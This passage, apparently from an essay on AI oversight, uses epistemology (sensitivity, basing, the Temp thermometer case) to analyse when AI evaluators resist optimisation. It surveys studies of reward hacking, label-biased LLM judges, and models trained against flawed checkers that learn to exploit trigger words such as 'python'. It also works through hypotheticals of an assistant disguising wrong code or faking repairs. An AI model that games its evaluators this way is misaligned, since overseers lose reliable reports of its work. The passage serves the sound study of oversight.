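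One objection to this view is that it seems to rule out ordinary inductive knowledge, where someone draws a conclusion about new cases from past ones. Suppose a programmer has seen a backup run every night for ten years and believes it will run tonight. If a disk were going to break at midnight and stop the backup, she would still believe this afternoon that it would run. Her belief is insensitive, yet it seems natural to say she knows the backup will run.

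Defenders can point out that people don't always count such beliefs as knowledge. Most people deny that Pritchard's ticket holder knows from the odds alone that she has lost, and Enoch and colleagues treat this reaction as evidence that sensitivity matters. But this reaction doesn't explain why the programmer seems to know about the backup. Their more cautious claim is easier to defend. They say only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal, and they leave open whether knowledge requires sensitivity.

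The cautious position is enough for oversight, and the objection is a useful warning about what an approval should claim. If approving a patch means that it handles the inputs listed in its specification, a good test can make the approval sensitive to whether that is true. But no reviewer can be sensitive to everything that could stop the patch from working in production for a year, such as a server failure in the eleventh month.

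### The zebra and the painted mule

The other main objection concerns closure, the principle that if someone knows one thing, knows that it implies another, and believes the second because of the first, then she knows the second too. Closure allows people to learn things by deduction without investigating each one separately.

Fred Dretske's example from 1970 suggests that sensitivity is incompatible with closure. A visitor to a zoo looks at a zebra in plain view and believes that it is a zebra. Her belief is sensitive, because if the animal weren't a zebra, it would probably be some other animal, such as a giraffe, and she would notice. If the animal is a zebra, it is not a mule cleverly painted to look like one. But her belief that it is not a painted mule is insensitive, because she would still hold it if the animal were one. If knowledge requires sensitivity, she can know that the animal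 is a zebra without knowing that it is not a painted mule.

Nozick accepted results like this because they offer an answer to scepticism. Someone can know that there is a table in front of her even if she doesn't know that she isn't a brain in a vat being fed the experience of a table. Many philosophers thought that this answer didn't justify giving up closure.

Suppose that of every 100 wrong patches a code reviewer sees, 95 are visibly broken and she rejects them all. The other 5 are made to look correct, and she approves them all. Her approvals are 95% sensitive to whether the code is correct, so she may well know that a given patch is correct. If the patch is correct, it is not wrong code made to look correct. But she believes this second claim even when it is false, so her sensitivity to it is zero.

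The reviewer loses all sensitivity in a single valid inference. Roush calls such a sudden loss "freefall" and argues that smaller losses are tolerable. If a chain of reasoning starts from a belief with 95% sensitivity and loses about 5% at each step, about 77% remains after four steps. An overseer could accept that as long as she knew how large the loss might be.

This is awkward for oversight because the reviewer approves disguised errors, so training against her can make them more common. Someone writing a safety report could start from her verdict that the code is correct and validly conclude that it contains no disguised errors, although nobody has looked for any. Her knowledge that the code is correct also depends on disguised errors being rare. If training makes 90 of every 100 wrong patches disguised, her sensitivity to correctness falls from 95% to 10%, and she has no way of noticing.

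One defense of sensitivity is to replace closure with a weaker principle, as Nozick did. Becker and Black explain in *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* that he held that knowledge passes to a conclusion only when the belief in the premise also tracks the truth of the conclusion. Before an overseer relies on a conclusion that follows from a verdict, she can apply this principle by checking whether the evaluator would have judged differently had that conclusion been false. This check would stop the writer of the safety report from claiming that there are no disguised errors.

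Roush at first kept closure by adding it to her definition of knowledge, so that people could know something either by tracking it or by deducing it from other things they know. Weatherson (2006), in *Tracking the Evidence*, objected that this made knowledge much too easy. Roush later dropped the clause because, over enough steps of deduction, the potential for error could grow without limit while the conclusion still counted as knowledge. She now looks for a condition that rules out such freefall, so that people can trust deduction wherever it holds.

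Other defenders require a person's reasons to be sensitive. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* proposes that a true belief is knowledge if it rests on reasons that would not hold if the belief were false, and claims that this preserves closure.

The zoo visitor can also argue that zoos hardly ever paint mules. Roush treats this as a further premise, so it doesn't show that seeing the zebra was enough, but it is a good premise at an ordinary zoo. The overseer's corresponding premise is that the assistant hardly ever disguises wrong code, which may be true before training and false afterwards.

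Whichever answer is best as a theory of knowledge, the reviewer will approve every disguised patch until someone changes how she judges. The overseer can give her a test that disguised patches fail. That makes her sensitive to the disguises the test covers, but the assistant may later produce others.

Sensitivity is also hard to satisfy when an evaluator judges its own verdicts. Suppose a reviewer approves a patch and also believes that her approval is not mistaken. If it had been mistaken, she would still have believed that it wasn't, so this second belief is insensitive however carefully she read the code. In *Dretskean Sensitivity and Higher-Level Knowledge*, Becker applies the sensitivity condition to reasons to answer the complaint that it makes such higher-level knowledge impossible or arbitrary. In practice, an overseer can instead have someone else run the patch through tests that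 the reviewer did not use. If the approval was mistaken, those tests may fail even though the reviewer is still confident.

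## The view that a verdict must rest on what makes the output good

When the developers first tested the comment-reading reviewer, her approvals were sensitive, but she never judged the code, which is what makes a patch work. On the view that a verdict must be properly based, this was already a reason not to train against her, however low her error rates were.

### Having a good reason and judging on it

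A person can have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a different reason. For example, Ingrid had excellent evidence that the neighbourhood was dangerous, but she believed it because of a black cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it.

Most accounts explain basing causally, so that a belief rests on a reason if the reason produces or sustains the belief. But not every cause of a belief is a basis for it. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets flustered and spills hot tea on his leg. Seeing Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for believing it. Similarly, if a thorough test takes so long that a reviewer approves the patch out of boredom before reading the result, the test causes her approval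 without being its basis.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to exclude such cases. Ru Ye requires that the reason cause the belief because the person thinks the reason supports it. John Turri requires that the causal process manifest one of the person's cognitive habits, such as a habit of drawing a certain kind of inference. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, and identifies a cause by whether changing it would change the belief. McCain's approach suits an overseer best, because she can alter a patch and resubmit it but can't easily find out what an evaluator thinks supports its verdict.

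Keith Lehrer describes a harder case. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he also committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth, so he believes it. He then finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and recognizes that it is sound. But he so badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found that the argument alone could not have convinced him. Lehrer thinks the argument can give the lawyer knowledge anyway. Alvin Goldman disagrees, because the lawyer holds the belief only on account of the cards. Marshall Swain tries to accommodate Lehrer's judgment by widening the notion of basing so that, roughly, a belief also rests on a reason that would have sustained it if the actual cause had been missing. Silva's *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing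 Requirement?* challenges the idea that a justified belief must be properly based.

Even if Swain is right about the lawyer, his wider notion is of no use in oversight. Suppose a reviewer has a passing test report but approves the patch because of its comments, though she would have relied on the report without them. Swain could say that her approval rests on the report, but she would still approve a broken patch with the same comments.

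An approval can also have two bases, each sufficient by itself. A reviewer who approves whenever the tests pass or the comments look careful has a good reason for many of her approvals, but the assistant can win her approval with careful-looking comments alone. An overseer therefore needs an evaluator that would withhold approval if the good reason were missing. The closest match to this requirement is the dispositional account, which Bondy (2017) lists in *Epistemic basing relation* among the alternatives to the causal account. On the dispositional account, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief if they lose the reason.

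### Correct because of competence

Ernest Sosa's view that Henry knows he is looking at a barn comes from a general theory. Sosa calls a performance apt if it succeeds through competence, and a belief is apt if it is true through the believer's competence. Archie's shot through the two gusts of wind was skilful and hit the target, but it was not apt. According to Carter's *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, the central claim of this tradition is that knowing something is just believing it aptly.

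This handles many Gettier-style cases well. Roddy, a farmer, sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. He is looking at a big hairy dog, but a real sheep is standing behind it. Roddy's eyesight is good and his belief is true, but his eyesight does not explain why the belief is true. John Greco's more definite version of the theory requires ability to be the most salient part of the explanation.

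Carter also uses the theory to explain why knowledge is more valuable than true belief alone. A good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine, so a true belief can't gain value just from the reliability of the method that produced it. But success through ability is an achievement, and people value achievements for their own sake. An overseer has a more practical reason to ask how an evaluator reached a correct verdict, because she will use it again on outputs that training has not yet produced.

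### A thermometer that always reads correctly

Pritchard describes a man, Temp, who finds out the temperature of a room by looking at a thermometer on the wall. The thermometer is broken, and its reading fluctuates at random within a certain range. But a hidden helper controls the thermostat, and whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, the helper brings the room to whatever temperature it shows. Temp is always right and has no reason to suspect anything, but he doesn't seem to know the temperature.

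None of the three conditions discussed so far explains why. Temp's record is perfect, and his beliefs are safe because the helper guarantees that they are true. They also seem sensitive. If the room had not been at 20 degrees, that would have been because the thermometer showed some other figure, and Temp would have believed that figure instead. Pritchard says the beliefs have the wrong direction of fit. Temp's beliefs should follow the temperature, but here the temperature follows his thermometer. Pritchard argues that no condition about what happens across possible worlds can capture this difference, since such a condition can require only that belief and fact match.

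A reviewer could be in Temp's position. Suppose she approves patches by tossing a coin, and the assistant sees which ones she approved and quietly repairs any faults in them before they enter the shared program. Every patch she approves then works, so an overseer who audits any number of approved patches will find nothing wrong. But the patches work because the assistant is well disposed, and the reviewer's approvals only determine which ones it repairs.

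Training against this reviewer would reward the assistant when she approves a patch, before any repair takes place, so the repairs take effort but bring no reward. If the developers also penalize long computations, training will tend to eliminate the repairs, and her approvals will be wrong as often as the assistant's first drafts are bad. The same applies in less outlandish cases. A reviewer who approves whatever a conscientious assistant submits is also right only because of the assistant, though it is at least easy to see that her approvals don't depend on the quality of the work.

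Pritchard concludes that knowledge requires both safety and ability, but some philosophers doubt that his theory can deny Temp knowledge. Its ability condition requires only that the true belief be a product of the person's ability, and Temp reads the thermometer competently. Christoph Kelp argues that the theory must therefore credit Temp with knowledge. Hudson agrees in *Saving Pritchard's anti-luck virtue epistemology*, after finding weaknesses in three arguments Pritchard gives to the contrary. He thinks Pritchard can still deny that Temp knows, but only by adding another requirement, which Hudson defends but admits is controversial. Fernando Broncano-Berrocal also argues that the theory is too weak to secure the direction of fit for which Pritchard introduced the ability condition.

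Sosa's and Greco's theories correctly imply that Temp lacks knowledge, because the helper explains his success rather than his own competence. Pritchard objects that they have trouble with lottery cases. A woman who concludes from the odds that her ticket has lost is right, and her skill in reasoning about probabilities seems to explain why she is right, yet she doesn't know that the ticket has lost.

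For oversight, both sides have a point. The evaluator must be skilled at telling good outputs from bad ones, and that skill must be the reason the verdict is correct. Using some skill along the way is not enough, since the reviewer who reads the comments may be an expert at reading comments. A skill that explains why the verdict is correct is also not enough if it is skill at calculating from the assistant's record that the next patch is probably fine.

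### When the way to win approval is to improve

If an evaluator approves outputs on the basis of what makes them good, a policy can win approval only by producing good outputs, and the more developers optimize for approval, the better the outputs get. This is the main argument that properly based verdicts remain reliable under optimization. Computer scientists have worked out a version of it for people, such as job applicants and borrowers, who adapt to the rules used to judge them.

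Early work in this field treated such adaptation as a threat. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes gaming as the use of methods that give someone an unintended advantage without being dishonest or against the rules, and it looks for decision rules that stay accurate despite gaming. But an applicant who learns that a company tests programming skill may respond by learning to program. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming, which changes the decision but not the quality it is supposed to track, from improvement, which changes both.

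The running example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, which leads applicants to contribute more. The extra contributions improve applicants' skills if contributing makes people better engineers, but leave them unchanged if good engineers merely tend to contribute. The company can't tell which is true from how well contributions predicted skill among past applicants, because both explanations fit that data.

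In the formal model, each person has features x, and a rule f assigns a score to those features. Changing the features by an amount a has a cost c(a; x), and the person chooses the change that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x). The improvement the rule brings about is the average quality after everyone has adapted minus the average quality before. The rule "incentivizes improvement" if this difference is positive and, by definition, incentivizes gaming otherwise. Because the definition uses an average, a rule can count as incentivizing improvement even if many people game it, as long as the others improve enough.

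Miller and colleagues show that a rule can encourage improvement even if it looks only at a feature that doesn't cause quality. In their counterexample, effort raises quality and quality raises a visible sign, but the sign has no effect on quality, and the rule rewards only the sign. People can change their effort, fake the sign directly, or do both. The result depends on a number k, which measures whether the two kinds of change are easier together or apart. If k is −0.5, they are easier together, the best response raises effort by 0.5, and average quality rises by 0.5. If k is 0, nobody changes their effort and quality stays the same. If k is 0.5, each kind of change makes the other harder, people reduce their effort, and quality falls by 0.5.

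The reviewer who rewards convincing explanations of a bug's cause is in the same position. Her rule improves the patches only if finding the real cause makes it easier to write a convincing explanation.

The counterexample matters for the basing view because a test result, like the visible sign in the example, is an effect of working code and doesn't cause the code to work. Yet an approval that rests on a good test seems properly based. According to the model, tests are useful because they reward improvement as long as the easiest way to pass them is to write working code. If the assistant can recognize the test inputs and return the expected answers without doing the calculation, it can pass with code that doesn't work. The argument for basing should therefore be that a verdict resists optimization if improving the output is the easiest way to change whatever the verdict rests on.

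Miller and colleagues also prove a result that explains why good incentives are hard to design. Anyone who had a general method for finding rules that lead to improvement could use it to discover which variables cause which, so finding such rules must be at least as hard as discovering causes, a notoriously hard problem in science. They mention employers who reward punctuality to make their staff more productive, although the evidence suggests that this doesn't work. An overseer of code is better placed than most, because she can change a line and run the program again. Someone who judges research reports would need to know which features of a report make its conclusions trustworthy, and she can't learn that from any record of correct verdicts.

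The people in this model know the rule and choose how to respond to it. A policy doesn't have to know the rule, so how hard a change is for a policy also depends on how easily training can find that change.

### What the verdicts of AI judges rest on

To test whether a language model judges texts by their content, researchers can keep the content fixed and change something else. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave two models pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of short stories, and asked them to pick the better text in each pair and explain why. They attached invented labels to the texts, such as a date of 2025 for one and 1950 for the other. Then they swapped the labels and asked again.

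On 100 pairs of factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times when it carried the 2025 label and 42 times when it carried the 1950 label. So at least 30 of its verdicts changed with the labels, and more may have, because changes in the opposite direction would shrink the difference. If one answer in such a pair is better, GPT-4o chose it under only one labelling, and only because the label happened to be on that answer. The other judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, shifted by 16 points on the same task. Both models also favoured texts labelled as human over texts labelled as the work of a language model. In all of these tests, neither model mentioned a label in its explanations, citing clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

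*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models and six kinds of label. Some of its results appear below, with the net shift in percentage points.

| Judge | Labels | Texts | Net shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku | New or old | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
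| GPT-4o | Human or language model | Stories | 16 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | New or old | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | New or old | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | 3 | 46% |

The paper's title is too strong, since some judges did report using the labels, at least on factual questions. Across all judges and labels, explanations mentioned the label in about 10% of cases for factual answers and 2% for stories, while the average shifts were 18 and 23 points, respectively. Labels for gender and ethnicity had little effect on any judge. An overseer can also learn little about a label's influence from whether a judge mentions it. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in almost half of its explanations, although swapping those labels had almost no net effect on its choices.

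These findings count heavily against another account of basing that Bondy lists, which appeals to the reasons people would give for their beliefs. By that standard, GPT-4o's verdicts rested on clarity and completeness. But an assistant that learned to end its answers with "written in 2025" would still have gained the model's approval.

A label such as "expert" can be evidence of quality when people apply it honestly, so it isn't always wrong to give it weight. The judges may also have used the labels mainly to decide between texts of similar quality, in which case most of their verdicts still depended on content. But even a label that only breaks ties benefits a policy that can add it freely. All six models in the 2026 study are old, and newer judges may behave differently.

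### Do the judges have good reasons that they don't use?

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, examined the internal workings of LLM judges. They had fifty openly available models pick the better answer in each pair from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer deliberately looks better on the surface. The models' verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, even after averaging over both orders of presentation. On an easier part of the benchmark, the typical judge agreed with people 89% of the time.

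The researchers then trained a probe for each judge, leaving the judge itself unchanged. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. The probes predicted the human labels with 84.6% accuracy.

Answer length explains part of the probes' 84.6% accuracy. The better answer on this benchmark is usually the shorter one, and a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time. A probe could do well just by detecting length and learning from the human labels to prefer shorter answers. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6%. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels reached 50.7%, so some signal beyond those nine features remained, and it was present in all fifty judges. But that signal is much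 weaker than the 84.6% suggests, and it may include surface features that nobody measured. This weakens the case that the judges, like Ingrid or the superstitious lawyer, had good reasons but judged on bad ones.

Information that someone could extract from a judge is also different from a reason that the judge has. Suppose a reviewer writes down every value that a program prints, and an expert who studies her notes can tell that the patch is broken. That doesn't mean the reviewer had a reason to reject it, since she may not have understood what the values meant. The probe is like the expert, because people had to train it on labelled examples before it could extract the information.

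Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that one can read the information from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information in reaching its verdict. They establish the first two and leave the third open. In their experiments on 41 of the judges, editing activations in the middle layers was enough to change verdicts, and they located some of the pathways that carry the biases. Switching off a few components reduced the preference for answers in a certain position by 33% to 54%.

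One of these experiments offers evidence on whether the judges had good reasons that they weren't using. The researchers removed the direction in each judge's activations that represents length, which eliminated the preference for longer answers. If the judges had been like a reviewer who knows that a patch is bad but is swayed by its comments, they should then have agreed with people more often, but their agreement stayed the same. This is evidence against the simplest comparison with Ingrid, though it isn't conclusive, because other biases might have replaced the preference for length. The findings do show that a judge's computation can contain information about quality that its verdict doesn't reflect.

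The probes' advantage also depends on the task. Across eight benchmarks, it was largest where length alone predicted the human labels well and nearly vanished where length predicted little. On two further tasks, where the judge scored a single answer against a list of criteria, the probes had no advantage.

An overseer might want to use the probe as the evaluator. In one test, the researchers trained a small model on preferences from LLMBar. Its accuracy was 46.3% when the judge's verdicts supplied the preferences, 78.7% when the probe supplied them, and 82.5% with human labels. This is encouraging, but the answers came from a fixed collection, so the model could not produce new answers that exploited the probe's errors. A probe that relies partly on length could be as easy to exploit as the judge it replaces, with the assistant writing answers that are too short instead of too long.

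### When an irrelevant feature does no harm

The basing view can easily become too strict. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number y, which is either 0 or 1. The model calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers "1" if z is greater than 0.5. Since z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, the model is right in all four cases even though it uses y. A tool that explained its output for x = 1 and y = 1 could reasonably list y as a factor.

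Vandenburgh uses the example to show that a safe output need not depend only on relevant features. The example counts equally against the view that a trustworthy verdict must rest only on what makes the output good. If x stands for working code and y for comments, comments have some effect on this evaluator's verdict, but no amount of commenting will make it accept a broken patch.

Small changes to the model can make y harmful. If it calculated z = x + 0.6y, a broken patch with comments would score 0.6 and pass. How the overseer uses the output matters too. If she kept Vandenburgh's original formula but rewarded the assistant with z itself rather than a pass or fail, a working patch would earn 1 without comments and 1.3 with them. Training would then encourage comments, though never as a substitute for working code.

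The basing requirement should therefore concern what can decide between approval and rejection. Comments may influence an evaluator as long as they can't get a bad patch approved. Understood this way, the basing requirement is close to a requirement of sensitivity over a wide range of possible outputs, including ones that the policy now rarely produces. The two requirements still differ in cases like Temp's, where the verdicts match the facts only because something adjusts the facts to fit the verdicts.

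### When good imitations surround a good judgment

Henry is looking at the one real barn among barn façades. Vandenburgh describes him as having the right belief for the right reason, but denies that he knows it is a barn. Sosa counts Henry's belief as apt. If Sosa is right, an evaluator can reach an apt verdict on one output even if it would be wrong about nearly everything else in the queue.

Vandenburgh thinks AI could create real surroundings of this kind by flooding people's sources of information with fabricated news stories and photographs. Once fakes are likely enough on a social network, nobody there can know without further evidence that a photograph is genuine, however carefully they look at it. This is true even though the genuine photographs and people's eyesight haven't changed.

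A defender of the basing view could answer that Henry's belief rested only on a barn-like appearance, which a façade shares, and not on the barn itself. But the same reasoning applies to a reviewer who reads code. She responds to what she can see of it, and someone could write bad code that looks the same to her. If her approvals therefore rested only on appearance, no fallible evaluator would ever give a properly based verdict, and the requirement would be useless for choosing between evaluators.

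Following the model of gaming and improvement, it is more helpful to compare the effort needed to repair a bug with the effort needed to imitate a repair. Suppose an approval is worth 10 units of effort to the assistant. Adding comments takes 1 unit, repairing a typical bug takes 4, and writing a fake repair that survives a careful reading takes 6. With the comment-reading reviewer, the assistant does best to add comments and leave the bug alone, for a gain of 9. With a careful reader, a real repair gains 6 and a fake one only 4, so the assistant repairs the bug. But if a difficult bug takes 8 units to repair, the real repair gains only 2, and the assistant does better to fake it, even though the reader judges the same way as before.

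Proper basing therefore removes the easiest ways to win approval but leaves the harder ones. How much protection this gives depends on the difficulty of the tasks and on the policy's skill at imitation, which training can change. An overseer can make imitation harder, for instance by running each patch on inputs the assistant has never seen. In the example, if that raised the effort needed for a convincing fake from 6 units to 9, the assistant would again do better to repair the difficult bug.

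## Which kinds of luck optimization exploits: evidence from training

Developers who choose an evaluator before training usually know how often it errs on a test set, but seldom what its verdicts are based on. Knowing the error rate would be enough if it predicted how training would turn out. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts in the research. The first is that reinforcement learning is robust to false approvals, and any exploitation of them comes from habits the model already had. The second is that training amplifies exploitation that is barely present at first. Experiments support both accounts, partly because researchers have studied different kinds of error.

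### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

Kazuki Egashira and colleagues compared several kinds of checker error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the researchers could choose which mistakes the checker made and still know which answers were right. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% after training with a perfect checker.

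In some runs the checker made random mistakes, approving a fixed share of wrong answers or rejecting a fixed share of right ones. In others the mistakes were systematic. One checker rejected right answers that used a common mathematical format. Another approved wrong answers that came within 10% of the true sum. Two more approved any answer that contained a particular word, either "Certainly" or "python". After 500 training steps, the researchers tested the models on 500 new sums.

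| Checker's mistakes | Qwen3-1.7B, right answers | OLMo3-7B, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves wrong answers within 10% of the true sum | 69.2% | 54.3% |
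| Approves any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and false rejections mostly just delayed training, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts. However, OLMo still trailed by more than 13 points when the checker rejected half of its right answers. Even a checker that rejected every right answer in English only delayed training, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to write answers that the language-identification program misclassified.

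Systematic false approvals did lasting harm. With the checker that accepted near misses, both models improved at first and then plateaued. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, which left almost no training signal. Training also plateaued in the "Certainly" condition, but in the "Python" condition it collapsed and left both models worse than before training.

The researchers then halved the range of tolerated near misses, so that the checker approved only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. These one-sided checkers started with a lower false-positive rate than the symmetric one, since they approved only some of the same mistakes. Yet training against them went worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided checkers pushed the models towards over- or underestimating. That makes sense if a model's answers scatter around a central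 value. A symmetric checker approves the most answers when that value is the correct one, whereas a one-sided checker approves more when it is shifted towards the tolerated errors.

### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

"Certainly" and "python" are equally easy to write, and neither word has anything to do with whether a sum is right, but the models learned to do different things along with them. When "Certainly" earned approval, the models put it at the start and then worked through the sum as usual, but when "python" did, they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output.

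Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by conditional advantage. For each answer, they take the reward a perfect checker would give, subtract the average for all attempts at the same sum, and divide by the standard deviation. This gives the answer's true advantage, A*. The conditional advantage of a trigger t, such as a word, is the average of A* over all answers that contain t.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a sum and gets two right. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. A phrase that appears in both right answers and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A phrase that appears only in the wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −1.

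The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that approved any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Before this training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of untrained answers | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
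| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A common phrase that correlated with wrong answers caused a collapse. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. A rarer phrase that correlated with wrong answers tended to disappear, because the answers that earned reward by being right didn't contain it. Phrases that correlated with right answers spread whether they started out common or rare, and true reward then levelled off.

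The harm therefore depends on the policy's habits as well as the checker's flaw. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the checker that ruined the other two models did not harm it. Habits can also make a flaw dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that other researchers first trained on data in which only 1.2% of examples contained an exploit. Two of the six began exploiting the checker within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Chance also plays a part, because in another study they summarize, training against the same kind of judge collapsed in five of ten runs.

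A flaw is also less dangerous if it works only some of the time. When including "python" got a wrong answer approved 80% of the time, training was very slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned nearly as well as with a perfect checker. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it on one step in two.

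The three outcomes also appeared in repeat runs and on a 32-billion-parameter model. But these results all come from one kind of arithmetic problem, with errors that the researchers planted. Natural errors, like those *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studies in a test suite already in use, may behave differently.

### What each view would have predicted

An overseer who chose the checker with the lower initial error rate would have chosen the worse one. At the start of training, the checker that wrongly accepted "reason step by" could have approved at most about 15% of OLMo's wrong answers, yet training against it left the model with almost no right answers. Training against the checker that approved 50% of wrong answers at random left the model with 87% right. If the overseer had measured again during training, as a reliabilist would advise, she would have seen the false-positive rate climb,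 but with the near-miss checker she would have had only about 50 steps to act.

Under the safety condition, she should look for wrong answers that the model could easily have produced, and a phrase's frequency is a fair measure of how easily. She would then have been right to worry more about "reason step by" than about "let me verify". But "to the result" was almost as common as "reason step by", and the runs with those two phrases ended 66 points apart. The one-sided checkers also do better on the condition than the symmetric one, because the symmetric checker could give every false approval that they could.

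If she had measured sensitivity by Roush's rates, she would have made the same mistakes as with accuracy and rejected the random checker first. A better test would have been to add a phrase to a wrong answer and resubmit it. This test identifies all the phrase checkers before training begins. However, it also wrongly flags the "let me verify" checker as a problem, since the model trained against that checker did nearly as well as with a perfect one.

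On the basing view, the same checkers fail, because a phrase alone can get a bad answer approved. The near-miss checker does better, because its verdicts at least depend on how close the answer is to the truth. But OLMo ended up with exactly the same score after training with that checker as with the one that approved bad answers because of the word "Certainly".

Testing a checker's basing, or its sensitivity over a wide range of outputs, can show whether a policy might exploit it. Neither test can separate "Certainly" from "python", because nothing in the checker distinguishes them. To tell them apart, the overseer has to study the policy, and Egashira and colleagues could calculate conditional advantage only because they had a perfect checker to compare with.

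### When random errors do harm

Training averages out random errors, but they can do a lot of harm when developers have a model retry until an evaluator approves one of its outputs. If an evaluator approves 10% of wrong answers, the chance that it rejects ten independent wrong answers in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it approves at least one of them about 65% of the time.

The result also depends on how rare good outputs are. Suppose a bug is so hard that only 1% of the assistant's patches fix it, and the developers keep asking for patches until the content evaluator approves one. Of 10,000 patches, 100 are correct and 9,900 are wrong. The evaluator approves 90 of the correct patches and 990 of the wrong ones, so only 8.3% of its approvals are right. When 60% of the patches were correct, 93.1% of the same evaluator's approvals were right. For even 90% of its approvals to be right on the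 hard bug, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.1%.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formulas. If π is the share of correct outputs, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, resampling until approval yields a correct output with probability Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π)) and takes 1 / (Tπ + F(1 − π)) attempts on average. For the hard bug, approval takes about nine attempts on average with the flawed evaluator and would take 100 with a perfect one, so the flawed one looks much more productive.

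Many evaluators give a score, and the overseer sets the threshold for approval. Raising the threshold cuts false approvals, but it also rejects more good outputs and takes more attempts. A ROC curve plots T against F for every possible threshold. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as the number of attempts grows without limit, accuracy usually approaches sπ / (sπ + 1 − π), where s is the slope of this curve at its strictest end. This slope is the likelihood ratio for the highest scores. A slope of 9 gives 90% accuracy if half of all outputs are correct, but only 8.3% if 1% are.

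Accuracy after a few attempts depends on the opposite end of the curve from accuracy after many, so early results are little help in predicting later ones. The paper proves that almost any early record is consistent both with an evaluator whose accuracy will approach 100% with more attempts and with one whose accuracy will approach zero. In one experiment on a school-level mathematics problem, several verifiers did almost equally well at choosing the best of up to three answers, but their accuracy diverged when there were more. An overseer can face this problem without training anything, because selection alone can put the evaluator in conditions where she hasn't tested it.

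The same ceiling appears in code generation. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry until their code passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran more thorough tests on it. Among the programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some of those models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because problems that take many attempts tend to be harder, and a program that passes the tests on a harder problem is more likely to be wrong.

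Random errors can ruin resampling yet only slow training down if the evaluator wouldn't repeat them on the same patch. When each verdict has a fresh chance of error, a wrong patch that slips through once will usually fail the next time, so correct patches earn more reward over many updates. But if the verdict on each patch is fixed, a wrongly approved patch earns reward every time. Dorner and colleagues prove that with fixed verdicts, as the penalty for moving away from the starting model shrinks towards zero, the policy that earns the most reward produces the same mix of outputs as resampling until approval. For the hard bug, that policy would be right 8.3% of the time. Training can therefore reinforce mistakes that look patternless on a test, provided that the evaluator repeats them and the policy can find them.

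### Verifiers that were more accurate and easier to exploit

Language models used as verifiers make mistakes that no one planted. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a two-stage check. Fixed rules compared each answer with the known solution, then a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules rejected.

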